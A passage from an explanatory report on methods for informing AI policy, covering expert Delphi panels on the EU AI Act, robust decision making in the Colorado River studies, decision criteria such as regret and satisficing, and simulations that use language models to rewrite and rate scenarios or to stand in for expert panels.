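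Some experts suggested that citizens' assemblies could help develop national and local plans for using AI. At the European level, the public could have a say through the Parliament, the drafting of technical standards and the AI Office's consultations. Global public participation looked hardest because it might require a new international organisation.

In the second round, the experts rated ways to keep the AI Act useful as the technology changes. Money and staff for enforcement came first, at 4.44 out of 5. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision before full compliance, came last at 3.39. Eighty percent of the experts disagreed that Europe should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, whereas RAND's experts, months later, picked voluntary standards as one of their two most promising categories.

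Part of this contrast comes from who sat on the panels. The European panel included very few people from industry and so may have had more faith in formal regulation, as Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge. The panels also answered different questions. The Europeans said what the European Union ought to do, while the Americans judged what could work against catastrophe in a country without a comprehensive federal law. Governments can also combine voluntary and binding rules. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a voluntary code of practice that developers of advanced models can sign and follow to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

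The European Union funded the research, and five officials answered in each round, but no formal response from the Commission or Parliament is known. Policy has since moved away from the panel's first priority. In 2025 the Commission proposed a package to simplify EU digital laws, and Ojanen and colleagues warn that it could remove some of the tools authorities need to enforce the AI Act.

### Which of these judgements belong to a lay panel

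None of the three studies gives a lay panel everything it would need to choose a policy.

| Study | Effectiveness | Desirability | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Pathways | Forecasts of risk with and without a policy | No ratings | Forecasts of adoption |
| Romanosky and colleagues | Average scores, according to ThinkTankWeekly | Mostly uncertain | Mostly uncertain, and lower by the end |
| Ojanen and colleagues | No estimates of risk reduction | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Ratings of probability from 1 to 5 |

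Desirability is a value judgement, so the lay panel should assess it. Its members would decide, for example, whether safer models are worth slower medical research, or whether a ban on open-source release is worth the loss to small companies and universities. Even expert panels disagree with one another about what is desirable. In an earlier Delphi study that Ojanen and colleagues cite, citizens' juries were among the least supported ways of governing AI. The lay panel still needs estimates of what a policy would achieve before it can judge whether the policy is worth its drawbacks.

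Experts and modellers should produce those estimates. Lay members can still test them by asking whether a predicted drop in risk would come from this policy or from others that tend to accompany it, a question that also applies to the API forecasts. They can do this without statistics by asking what else would be different in a world that had adopted the policy.

Feasibility is partly technical and partly political. Specialists can assess whether inspectors could detect a forbidden training run, but whether politicians would pass the law is a forecast about people, and a lay panel's recommendation could change the outcome. If organisers drop every option that experts consider politically unrealistic, the panel can never show that the public would support one of them, and the experts' pessimism becomes partly self-fulfilling. This is a practical risk because RAND's experts put mandatory audits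 among the least promising options, partly, it seems, for political reasons.

Organisers could avoid this by leaving mandatory audits on the list, with the experts' estimates of how much audits would reduce risk, what they would cost and whether enough qualified auditors exist. They could withhold the forecast of whether the legislature would agree until the members had decided whether they wanted audits. The members might then recommend mandatory audits and, in case the legislature refuses, a disclosure programme that companies could begin immediately.

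## The Colorado River study and the testing of plans against many futures

The three panels judged whether AI policies would work, but they could not show the conditions under which a policy would fail. Robust decision making is designed to find those conditions, and one of its largest applications concerns the Colorado River. RAND used the method in a study of the river that the American government released in 2012, and federal officials used a similar analysis to prepare the river's new operating rules in 2026. The case includes only the modelling stage. Specialists helped build the models and define failure, but nobody ran a formal expert elicitation, and no lay panel weighed the results.

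### A river with more claims than water

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and 4.5 million acres of farmland. In 1922 the states along it agreed to share 15 million acre-feet of water a year, half for the four upstream states (the Upper Basin) and half for the three downstream states (the Lower Basin). An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,230 cubic metres. The United States later promised Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet a year. But the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) puts the river's average natural flow at 14.6 million acre-feet a year since 1906, and at only 12.4 million since 2000.

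The Bureau, the federal agency that runs the main dams, began a joint study with the seven states in 2010. They wanted to know whether the river could meet their needs until 2060, and what to do if it could not. RAND researchers joined a team of agency staff and engineering consultants (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012, *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*).

In a study of this kind, the parties must first settle what they want, what they could do, what they are unsure of, and which model to use to link actions to results.

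| Element | In the 2012 study |
|---|---|
| Goals | Enough water passes from the Upper to the Lower Basin (7.5 million acre-feet a year, averaged over ten years); the surface of Lake Mead stays above 1,000 feet; further goals for hydropower, wildlife and recreation |
| Options | Current management, or one of four packages of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination |
| Uncertain factors | River flows, six levels of demand, two sets of assumptions about how the reservoirs operate |
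| Model | The Bureau's own simulation of the river and 12 reservoirs, month by month from 2012 to 2060 |

The river flows came from historical records, reconstructions of earlier climates and climate models. The study combined them with the levels of demand and the operating assumptions to produce 23,508 simulated futures. Current management failed to meet the parties' goals in many of them.

### Scenario discovery

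Because 23,508 results are too many to read one by one, analysts use scenario discovery to search for the conditions that make an option fail. They mark each run as a success or a failure, and an algorithm then looks for a short description of the conditions that separate failures from successes. A good description has high coverage, meaning it includes most of the failures, and high density, meaning most of the futures it includes are failures. Improving one usually worsens the other.

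The labelling rule shows the trade-off. It failed in 52 of 100 futures, and an analyst could describe those failures narrowly or broadly:

| Description of the failures | Futures included | Failures among them | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20% of readers heed a label | 20 | 20 | 100% | 38% |
| At most 40% of readers heed a label | 40 | 34 | 85% | 65% |

The rule fails in every future that fits the narrow description, but most of the failures fall outside it. The broad description covers nearly two-thirds of the failures, but it also includes six futures in which the rule works. A government that wants early warning would prefer the broad description.

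The Colorado's Lower Basin was likely to run short of water when the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Both conditions have occurred in the historical record. In the climate projections, all of which were at least 2°F warmer, the Lower Basin was vulnerable even with slightly more rain and snow than the historical average. The Upper Basin's main weakness appeared only in projections of declining flow, so a study that relied on past records would have missed it.

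The search can also show which disagreements don't matter. In the terrorism insurance case, Lempert and colleagues report that only two of the 17 uncertain factors strongly separated the futures in which renewal saved money from those in which it did not. These were the payment to uninsured owners and the likelihood of an attack that caused more than $40 billion in losses, so legislators could leave the other 15 factors unresolved.

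### Plans that respond to what happens

The river study identified some measures that helped consistently, including conservation in cities and on farms and the desalination of groundwater. But building everything at once would waste money if the coming decades were wet, so the analysts simulated adaptive plans. In each simulated year, the model checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell (the largest reservoir upstream) and the flow over the previous five years. When these dropped below preset values, it added the next measure on a list, starting with those that yielded the most water per dollar.

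Stakeholders built the packages with a software tool. One package focused on reliable supply and another on the environment. A third combined all the measures in those two, and a fourth kept only the measures they shared. In futures with declining flow, Lake Mead was critically low in the fewest years under the reliability package and the all-inclusive one, at a cost of $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion and protected the lake less well. The package of shared measures avoided controversy and limited costs but could do less about shortages.

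The southern California water agency's plan that Lempert and colleagues describe failed in 120 of 200 futures, costing at least 20% more than the best estimate in each. The analysts kept the plan's early steps but let the agency check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand and adjust the plan if it was. This flexibility cut the number of failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with more water recycling and more storage of surplus water, which failed in 25.

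An AI law could include similar triggers, such as requiring stricter testing once the number of serious incidents passes a set limit. This would require an agreed way to count incidents and a regulator able to act before the next generation of models arrives. A reservoir's level is much easier to measure, and it changes slowly enough for people to respond.

Adaptive plans can also run out of options. Evan Bloom, one of the RAND analysts, extended the river study and estimated that the measures already considered would no longer be enough if the probability of a severe decline in flow were above roughly 30%. The states would then probably need something more drastic, such as water markets or new pricing. This threshold makes the experts' task easier, because they need only say whether the probability is above or below it.

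### Choosing between options without agreed probabilities

Suppose a government is considering three policies for powerful AI models: licensing, which requires developers to get permission before release; mandatory incident reporting; and no new rule. Analysts score each policy from 0 to 100 in four futures. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress, few accidents | One major accident | Many small accidents |
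|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 55 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Incident reporting | 70 | 75 | 48 | 65 |
| No new rule | 80 | 85 | 10 | 40 |

If the government trusts a set of probabilities, it can calculate each policy's expected score by multiplying each score by the probability of that future and adding up the results. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, licensing gets:

0.4 × 55 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.1 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 58

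Two other criteria do without probabilities:

- Regret is the best score that any option achieves in a future minus the score of the option in question. After a major accident, licensing scores 70 and no new rule scores 10, so no new rule has a regret of 60. A cautious government picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.
- Satisficing means setting a threshold for an acceptable result and measuring the share of futures in which an option meets it.

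| Policy | Expected score | Largest regret | Futures with a score of at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 58 | 25 | 4 of 4 |
| Incident reporting | 69.3 | 22 | 3 of 4 |
| No new rule | 71 | 60 | 2 of 4 |

Adding no new rule has the highest expected score, incident reporting has the smallest maximum regret, and licensing meets the threshold most often. To choose among them, the government has to decide whether it cares most about the average result, how far it might fall short of what was possible, or staying above a minimum. The rankings do not differ because of a mistake by the analysts, and better data on the four futures would not resolve the difference.

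This is a value judgement, and a lay panel can make it without learning the technical terms. Compared with no new rule, licensing scores 25 points lower in each of the two calm futures, 60 points higher after a major accident and 10 points higher if there are many small ones. The organisers could ask whether members would accept that trade-off. They could also ask whether any result is so bad that a policy must avoid it in every future. The threshold matters as much as the criterion. If the panel raised it from 50 to 60, incident reporting would pass in three futures and the other two policies would each pass in two.

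The analysts can show how far the probabilities would have to move to change which policy has the highest expected score. Suppose the chance of many small accidents stays at 10%, and the two calm futures share the remaining probability equally. Adopting no new rule scores highest if the chance of a major accident is below about 14%, incident reporting scores highest between about 14% and 41%, and licensing scores highest above that. Incident reporting is therefore the best option both for an expert who puts the chance at 20% and for one who puts it at 35%.

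A weakness of regret is that it depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a total ban that scores 20, 20, 95 and 30. Its largest regret is 65, so nobody using this criterion would choose it. But its 95 raises the best score for the major accident, which increases incident reporting's largest regret from 22 to 47. Licensing's largest regret stays at 25, so licensing now wins. Whoever writes the list can therefore change the result by adding an option that has no chance of winning. Satisficing does not have this problem because each option has to meet a fixed threshold.

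The scores also depend on a value judgement. To give licensing 55 points, someone has to decide how much safety would make up for a given delay to useful products. Separate scores for each goal would leave that decision to the panel but make the table longer.

### The river's new rules in 2026

After the 2012 study, the states and the Bureau of Reclamation went on to develop the measures that carried the least regret. They then needed new operating rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead, because the 2007 rules were about to expire. The Bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains how decision making under deep uncertainty, a family of methods that includes RAND's, became the analytical framework for choosing them. The Bureau tested each option against 1,200 futures running from 2027 to 2060, which combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels. It ran more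 than 100 analyses covering 17 subjects, including fish, electricity and air quality, and kept them separate instead of adding them into one score.

The Bureau chose satisficing as its measure, which means it judged each option by whether it met set goals. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month, ten feet above the level at which its dam can no longer generate power. The Bureau also looked for the conditions in which each option would miss its goals. The "Supply Driven" option, for example, was likely to miss the Lake Powell goal in any future with a ten-year drought that averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The worst ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, and readers can compare the two figures without having to trust a particular climate model.

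Few modelling projects have done as much to include outsiders. In 2023 the Bureau gave six training webinars for states, tribes, cities, irrigation districts, researchers and Mexican officials. It also published a website where users could design their own rules for the reservoirs, set their own goals and see how often the rules met them. By November 2025, the site's 791 registered users had created 356 strategies. The site also played a major role in shaping one of the options in the official draft. This shows that people outside the modelling team can help design and test plans. It does not replace a panel chosen by lot, because the people who take part mostly have a stake in the river and time to learn.

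The main disputes were about what to count as success and which futures to emphasise. The City of Phoenix (2026), which gets 40% of its water from the Colorado, praised the new framework but criticised how the Bureau had used it. It argued that the thresholds for household water and reservoir levels had no stated basis, and that some outcomes the Bureau counted as successes would severely disrupt cities. It also objected that the economic analysis left out cities and industry, and so covered less than 1% of Arizona's economy. Phoenix had an obvious interest in stricter thresholds. Still, the Bureau had set them in meetings with agencies and subject specialists, even though how much disruption a household should tolerate is a value judgement.

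Castle, Fleck and colleagues (2026), six people with long experience of the river, wanted the Bureau to concentrate on the dry futures. Half the years since 2000 had been dry or critically dry by the Bureau's own definitions, and the flow from 2020 to 2025 averaged only 10.8 million acre-feet a year. They also objected that no option contained compulsory cuts in the Upper Basin. Without such an option, the analysis of 1,200 futures could not show how well those cuts would work.

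The Bureau hardly disagreed about the driest futures. The Bureau of Reclamation concedes in its draft environmental statement, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), that even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise storage. Castle and colleagues quote one of its officials as saying that all the options perform unacceptably in those futures; even the most robust option on a list can therefore be a bad one.

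The states missed a February deadline for an agreement. Myskow (2026) reported in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* that by June the river was having its worst water year on record, and the Bureau had announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if the deadlock continued. The Bureau completed the final environmental statement in July. Modellers had again tested each option for the statement on 400 flow sequences, according to Callihan (2026) in *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses*. On 21 August the Interior Department (2026) issued a ten-year framework, with detailed rules for 2027 and 2028 only. The states still had no deal, as Winslow (2026) noted in *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*, and the two reservoirs together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

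This is strong uptake of the method, since a government made it the framework for a binding decision about a river that 40 million people use. It is weaker evidence that the method helps people agree. The southern California agency won broad support for its plan, even from customers who doubted climate change, but the parties there were mainly deciding how to invest, while those on the Colorado were deciding who would lose water. Simulations can show how large the cuts need to be, but not which farms and cities should bear them.

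### Why a share of futures is not a probability

An option that meets a goal in 70% of the Colorado River study's 1,200 futures does not have a 70% chance of success, because the Bureau chose many of those futures for being unusual.

The study took its 400 flow sequences from five sources. Thirty-six replay the flows of 1988–2023 from different starting years, 64 come from climate models, and 100 combine a long-term drying trend with larger swings. Another 50 draw on a severe drought of the sixteenth century. The last 150 combine climate-model flows with a reconstructed pattern of wet and dry years from the distant past. For the last two groups, an algorithm repeatedly picked the sequence that differed most from those already in the set. This method covers a wide range of conditions without gaps, but it ignores how often each condition occurs. The Bureau had removed 996 very wet sequences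 from the 5,600 candidates for the last group because it considered their high flows dubious.

The effect on the percentages can be large. The Bureau had 100 drought sequences but used only 50, to save computing time. Suppose an option fails in all 50 and in 70 of the other 350 sequences, a failure rate of 30%. If the Bureau had used all 100 drought sequences and the option had failed in every one, the rate would have been 38%, with no change in the river or the option.

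The Bureau accepts this and uses the percentages to rank options, not to state their chances of success. Ranking reduces the problem but does not remove it. If one option tends to fail in droughts and another in floods, adding dry futures to the set will make the second look more robust. Findings about the conditions in which an option fails depend less on the mix of futures. For example, it is useful to know that an option is likely to fail in a ten-year drought drier than 11.9 million acre-feet a year, however many such droughts the set contains.

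### What hydrology has and AI lacks

The river model is well supported. Water that flows into a reservoir must flow out, evaporate, seep away or stay there. The dams have known capacities and written operating rules. Flow records go back to 1906, and reconstructions reach centuries further. Engineers can run the model on past flows and compare the reservoir levels it produces with the measured ones.

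The parts of the analysis that concern people are much less reliable than the rest. Castle and colleagues found that the Bureau had assumed Upper Basin demand 40% to 50% above recent use, though they thought this had a modest effect on the main results. According to Phoenix, the Bureau also largely left out what would happen if a reservoir fell so low that water could no longer pass the dam, saying it could not predict how the federal government would respond.

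With AI, nearly everything that matters is of this second, human kind, including how quickly companies release models, whether users rely on them, and how rivals and regulators react. No conservation law limits how far a dangerous capability can spread, and there is no century of comparable data, so an analyst can write a model but has little to test it against.

RAND had faced a similar problem with energy technology. In a study from 2000, Robalino and Lempert simulated how businesses would adopt cleaner technology under carbon taxes, subsidies, both or neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They kept only the versions that reproduced the economic growth and energy use of 1950–2000, which left 1,611 futures. Emissions for the middle of the twenty-first century still differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures. They could not use the model for prediction, but they could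 use it to find the assumptions under which adding a subsidy to a tax helped. A model of AI policy could be used in the same way, though there is much less history for ruling out bad versions.

So far, RAND's own specialists in the method have approached AI without a simulation. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop in Washington in June 2024. Twelve business leaders, technologists, officials and former members of Congress read two scenarios for 2045 in which AI helped people flourish. They then worked backwards from these outcomes to identify what would have to happen from 2025 onwards, using three historical cases, such as the spread of electricity, to keep their thinking realistic. The exercise produced policy ideas, including more flexible regulation, but it could not show when those policies would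 fail, because both scenarios were successes and nobody ran a model. The organisers recommend more detailed scenarios based on data, a wider range of participants, and letting participants write the scenarios.

### Lempert's case for public deliberation, and false precision

Lempert argues that decisions about large social changes depend on values, and that scientific evidence should inform debate about them, not replace it. He recommends using several models, learning as events unfold, and having experts, officials and the public work out robust policies together. He believes this could repair the broken conversation between them. In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, Lempert (2025) adds that rapid change makes experts more necessary, because intuition fails in unfamiliar conditions, but also harder to trust, because events surprise them too. He wants experts to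 help the public find policies that turn out well whatever happens, instead of telling it what will happen.

The argument is strongest on trust. An expert who explained in advance what a dry decade would do to each plan keeps their credibility when one comes, unlike an expert who predicted a wet decade. The approach also gives the public a real task, since somebody has to choose the goals and thresholds. But there may be no policy that turns out well in every future, as the driest futures on the Colorado show. A panel would then have to decide which failures it could accept, and it should be told this at the start. The Colorado study does not test Lempert's larger hope, because the people who worked with the Bureau's models mostly represented governments and organised interests.

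Simulations can also lend false precision to guesses. The 23,508 futures are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all came from one model of the river and an error in that model would appear in every run. In a set of slides, Lempert warns that "misplaced concreteness" can blind decision makers to surprise. He directs the warning at conventional predictions, but a panel told that a policy "succeeds in 73.4% of futures" could make the same mistake.

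Because the inputs for AI are mostly judgements, organisers would do better to leave such percentages out of the presentation. They could state results as conditions, such as that a labelling rule fails if no more than one reader in five heeds the label, and list what the model leaves out. If the preferred option also works under every change of assumption that members ask the analysts to try, that is a better reason for members to rely on it than the number of runs.

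## A simulation of AI policies on scenarios written by lay people

AI policy has no model as well tested as the one for the Colorado River, so Barnett and colleagues tried language models instead. Their simulation, presented in June 2026, tests combinations of policies on short stories about AI in the American news media. The project includes part of each stage. Experts estimated the policies' costs but not the risks, an algorithm searched a vast number of policy combinations but tried them on only a few stories, and lay people proposed and rated policies without meeting to discuss them.

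### Who supplied the stories, policies and ratings

| Part of the simulation | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| List of 50 harms | People who wrote stories about AI and the news, which researchers then sorted |
| Nine test stories | GPT-4, an OpenAI language model |
| 62 policies | 40 lay people |
| Public support for each policy | 86 other lay people |
| Cost of each policy | The simulation's four authors |
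| Rewritten stories and ratings of harm | o3-mini, a later OpenAI model |

In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write three stories for each of 50 harms, all set in the United States in 2029, so lay people's writing shaped the scenarios only through the list of harms. GPT-4 could usually keep a story to one harm, whereas people's stories tend to mix several. But it failed to portray 11 of the harms reliably, and the researchers dropped them. These included discrimination, possibly because OpenAI had trained the model to avoid offensive content. This method can therefore exclude a serious harm before anyone has proposed a policy for it.

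GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act were in force. A group of 234 US residents rated both versions from 1 to 5 for severity (how bad the harm is), magnitude (how many people it could affect) and plausibility.

The policies came from two online surveys in the United States, reported in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025). Forty people read some of the stories and wrote who could prevent the harm and how. The researchers merged similar answers and removed those that no law could bring about, such as families discussing the news together. Another 86 people rated their agreement with each remaining proposal from 1 to 7 and its priority as low, medium or high. Neither group was a representative sample.

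The simulation covers three of the harms: political manipulation (31 proposed policies), unemployment (16) and sensational news (26). Some policies are proposed for more than one harm. Each harm has three stories of about 340 words.

### How a set of policies gets its score

For each set of policies, o3-mini rewrites the three stories as though a legislature had enacted the whole set, then rates the new versions. In one original story about manipulation, a tired labourer reads that drinking pesticide helps people lose weight and considers trying it. In a version rewritten under eight policies, including compulsory fact-checking, the headline still appears, but with a notice that AI helped write the article. The labourer still finds such headlines appealing, but the story no longer mentions any plan to drink pesticide.

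The score of a set is:

α × M − β × C + γ × D

- M is the reduction in harm. For each story, it equals 0.65 times the fall in severity plus 0.35 times the fall in magnitude, and the researchers average this over the three stories.
- C is the total cost of the policies. Each costs between 1 (manageable within existing budgets) and 3 (needs substantial new funding), averaged over the four authors' ratings.
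- D is public support. For each policy, the researchers multiply average agreement by average priority, then average the results over the set.
- α, β and γ are weights that add up to 1. Policymakers can change them to suit their own priorities.

For example, if severity falls from 4.2 to 3.0 and magnitude from 4.0 to 3.2, M for that story is 0.65 × 1.2 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 1.06. The three quantities have different units, so the researchers first rescale each one by its average and spread across 1,000 random sets. They also discard a set if a story's plausibility is below 3, but this almost never happened.

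The cost of a set of policies is the sum of their costs, but its public support is the average of their support scores. The most popular policy against manipulation is for technology companies to be transparent about how they collect and use data, with a support score of 19.74 and a cost of 2. The runner-up is for news publishers to be transparent about any use of AI in stories, with a score of 18.90 and a cost of 1. Adding the runner-up to the favourite raises the cost to 3 and lowers average support to 19.32, even though people rated their agreement with the runner-up at 6.75 out of 7. The researchers chose an average so that the algorithm would not simply select every policy. As a result, only the harm term can justify adding a second policy to the favourite.

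The cost ratings also have problems. Any one of the four authors could rule out a policy as legally or technically impossible, and the algorithm then excluded it whenever cost had any weight. They ruled out a government requirement that journalists label any use of AI, presumably on legal grounds. Yet they gave the lowest possible cost to having news publishers label it themselves, and o3-mini then rewrote the stories as though that policy were law, so the simulation gives a voluntary label the effect of a compulsory one. The panel also ruled out a government campaign on the harms of AI-generated news, but gave a low cost to a campaign on the harms of AI in general. A panel of outside lawyers, editors and officials might have caught such inconsistencies, and the researchers recommend using one in practice.

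### How the genetic algorithm searches

Each of the 31 policies against manipulation is either in a set or out of it, which gives 2³¹ possible sets, or just over two billion. Without the nine policies that the authors ruled out, 2²² sets remain, about four million. Rewriting three stories for each would still cost far too much. A genetic algorithm tests a small share of the sets and builds new ones from those that score well, in a process modelled on evolution:

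1. The algorithm creates a population of random sets (201 of them for manipulation) and scores each one.
2. It copies the three best sets unchanged into the next generation.
3. It picks two parent sets at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance.
4. In 80% of cases it recombines them, swapping a stretch of one parent's list for the same stretch of the other's. Otherwise it copies the parents as they are.
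5. It mutates the two children. Every policy has a 3% chance of switching from in to out, or from out to in.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the new generation is full, then scores that generation and starts again from step 2. It stops after a preset number of generations without a new best score.

In this invented example with six policies, 1 means that a policy is in the set. The parents swap the middle three columns.

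| | Labels | Fact checks | School lessons | Audits | Cited sources | Open data rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parent B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Child of A, with B's middle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Child of B, with A's middle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same child after a mutation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither parent contained audits, so only the mutation could introduce them. With 22 policies, mutation changes about half of all children in at least one place.

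The algorithm can settle on a set that beats all similar sets but miss a better one that is quite different, so the researchers ran it more than once for each harm and each choice of weights. Each run took a couple of days and cost $60 to $180.

### Which policies won

The table shows the results for seven choices of weights, averaged over the three harms.

| Emphasis | Weights (harm, cost, support) | Fall in severity | Fall in magnitude | Average number of policies |
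|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Only harm | 1, 0, 0 | 1.76 | 1.60 | 11 |
| Mostly harm | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.58 | 1.43 | 5 |
| Public support ignored | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.67 | 1.49 | 3 |
| Cost ignored | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.63 | 7 |
| Mostly support | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Mostly cost | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 2 |

With equal weights, the winning set against manipulation contained only the data transparency rule for technology companies. When only harm counted, one winning set against sensational news contained 12 policies. The authors had ruled out four of them, including a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts. Two-thirds of the runs that excluded cost selected at least one ruled-out policy.

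About two-thirds of the winning sets were unique, so policymakers should give little weight to any single winner. The policies that recur across sets are more informative. Transparency by news publishers about their use of AI appeared in 50% of the winning sets against manipulation and 56% of those against sensational news. Against unemployment, the most frequent policies were for publishers to strengthen the human element in journalism and not to replace journalists with AI, each appearing in 50% of the winning sets.

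Three well-chosen policies reduced severity by 95% as much as 11 did, and a single policy often reduced it by almost three-quarters as much. Perhaps the policies overlap, so that labels add little once fact-checking is in place. Or perhaps o3-mini writes a milder story whenever it has to mention a new law. The researchers could test the second explanation by asking it to rewrite the stories under a law unrelated to the news, such as new parking rules. If severity still fell by a point, most of the apparent benefit would come from the rewriting.

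The researchers also searched all 62 policies at once, using two stories for each harm. Equal weights produced sets of eight policies on average, compared with one or two when they treated each harm separately, so the effect of the weights depends on the search. Nearly three-quarters of the chosen policies came from the list for manipulation and only two from the list for unemployment. Measures such as union rules on layoffs help with only one of the three harms, so they do badly when the score is an average over all three, and a government that used this method would neglect displaced workers without deciding to.

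### How closely the model's ratings match people's

Because people could not rate thousands of rewritten stories, the researchers adjusted o3-mini's instructions until its ratings resembled human ones. They asked it to imagine five judges, including a venture capitalist, a professor and a mother who follows the news, and used the combination whose ratings best matched people's.

The 234 raters from 2024 hardly agreed with one another (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so Barnett and colleagues recruited another 109 people to rate 18 stories about the three harms, with about 36 people rating each story. The correlation between o3-mini's ratings and the new raters' average ratings was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility. o3-mini's ratings didn't match those of any of the demographic groups compared much better than the others.

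These figures are respectable, but 18 stories is a small sample. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for the severity correlation runs from about 0.52 to 0.92. More importantly, the simulation depends on differences between two versions of a story, and a correlation cannot show whether the model gets the size of those differences right. If o3-mini spread its ratings twice as widely as people do, the correlation would stay the same, but every fall in severity would double.

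There are signs that the simulation exaggerates how much policies reduce severity. In the 2024 study, human raters thought the EU's transparency rules reduced severity by 0.38 points on average, by 0.67 for manipulation and by 0.56 for unemployment. The winning policy sets in the simulation reduced it by 1.19 to 1.76 points. Part of this gap is legitimate, since the algorithm could choose the best of many sets, while the human raters judged a single law. But choosing the highest score also favours sets whose stories happened to turn out mild. Rewriting the winning sets' stories several more times and having people rate the results would show how much of the reduction was luck.

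o3-mini both wrote and rated the new versions, and language models sometimes favour their own work. The researchers argue that this bias would inflate all the reductions alike and leave the ranking unchanged. When they had two of Anthropic's Claude models rate the stories instead, the ratings were lower overall but the reductions were not significantly different. This supports using o3-mini as a judge but doesn't test its reliability as a writer, because the Claude models rated the same rewritten stories.

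### Perceived harm and real harm

Because the ratings capture only perceived harm, Barnett and colleagues present the method as a cheap way to decide which policies deserve proper study.

One of the researchers' own examples shows how far perceived harm can diverge from real harm. In the original story, about unemployment, a journalist named Jenna loses her job to AI. The researchers had o3-mini rewrite it under two policies, one to strengthen the human element in journalism and one to limit AI in news stories. In the new version, Jenna enjoys a newspaper full of warm, human writing, but she still does not work there. She has left because of the "shifting demands of the industry", with no mention of a layoff. Readers may well find this version less severe, though it contains no evidence that either policy would have saved a job.

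The labelling rule raises the same problem. In this simulation, whether publishers comply and readers heed a label depends on the actions o3-mini generates for the characters, and neither assumption appears as a number the analysts could change. The analysts also instructed the model to treat subtle or ignored labels as weak protection when rating stories. That is sensible, but it makes a label's score depend largely on whether the characters happen to notice it.

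The method is almost the reverse of the Colorado study, which tested a handful of options in 1,200 futures. This simulation searches among millions of possible policy sets, using three stories per harm. The search can suggest combinations that nobody had thought of, but it cannot show under which conditions a combination fails. To find those conditions, the researchers would have to write versions of each story in which publishers evade the rules, AI improves faster than expected or readers ignore warnings, and test the leading sets in all of them.

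The researchers cite some evidence for the approach, from work in which language models predicted the results of social science experiments better than human forecasters did. But those experiments measured how people responded to a specific treatment, whereas a national law takes years to work and changes how companies behave. A fairer test would be to run the simulation on past media laws whose effects researchers have measured, choosing obscure ones so that the results are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

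### Language models in place of expert panels

The simulation used language models to judge the effects of policies. Other researchers have tried language models in the expert stage, where they could save far more time because a Delphi study with human experts usually takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with five copies of a language model, each playing a different specialist, and had another copy summarise their answers between rounds.

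The researchers first tested the panels on questions with known answers. A panel saw how various AI agents had scored on a cybersecurity benchmark and estimated the score of an agent it had not seen. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.98 with the true scores. Their average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. The accuracy largely disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, which suggests that the models had been using relevant knowledge. However, estimating one score from a table of similar scores is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe, for which there is no such table. The panels also answered in a single round, so the test did not measure whether Delphi feedback improves estimates.

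The comparison with human experts is more relevant. In a study of how much AI would help people to develop malware, two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by 5 points, and Claude's by 12.8. Both models estimated that melting ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres to sea level by 2050 under high warming, while the human experts estimated 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. The models were closest to the experts on questions near a known baseline and furthest from them on long-range questions and open-ended counts, such as the number of future attackers. Many questions about AI catastrophe are also long-range or ask for open-ended counts.

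A panel of copies of one model also looks more united than it should. In a study of ransomware, when one model played different specialists, their answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and only 0.5 after feedback. When different models played the same specialist, their answers still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. Five characters played by one model are therefore closer to a single opinion than to five separate ones. An organiser who wants a range of views should use several models and report their first-round answers. Even then, models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes.

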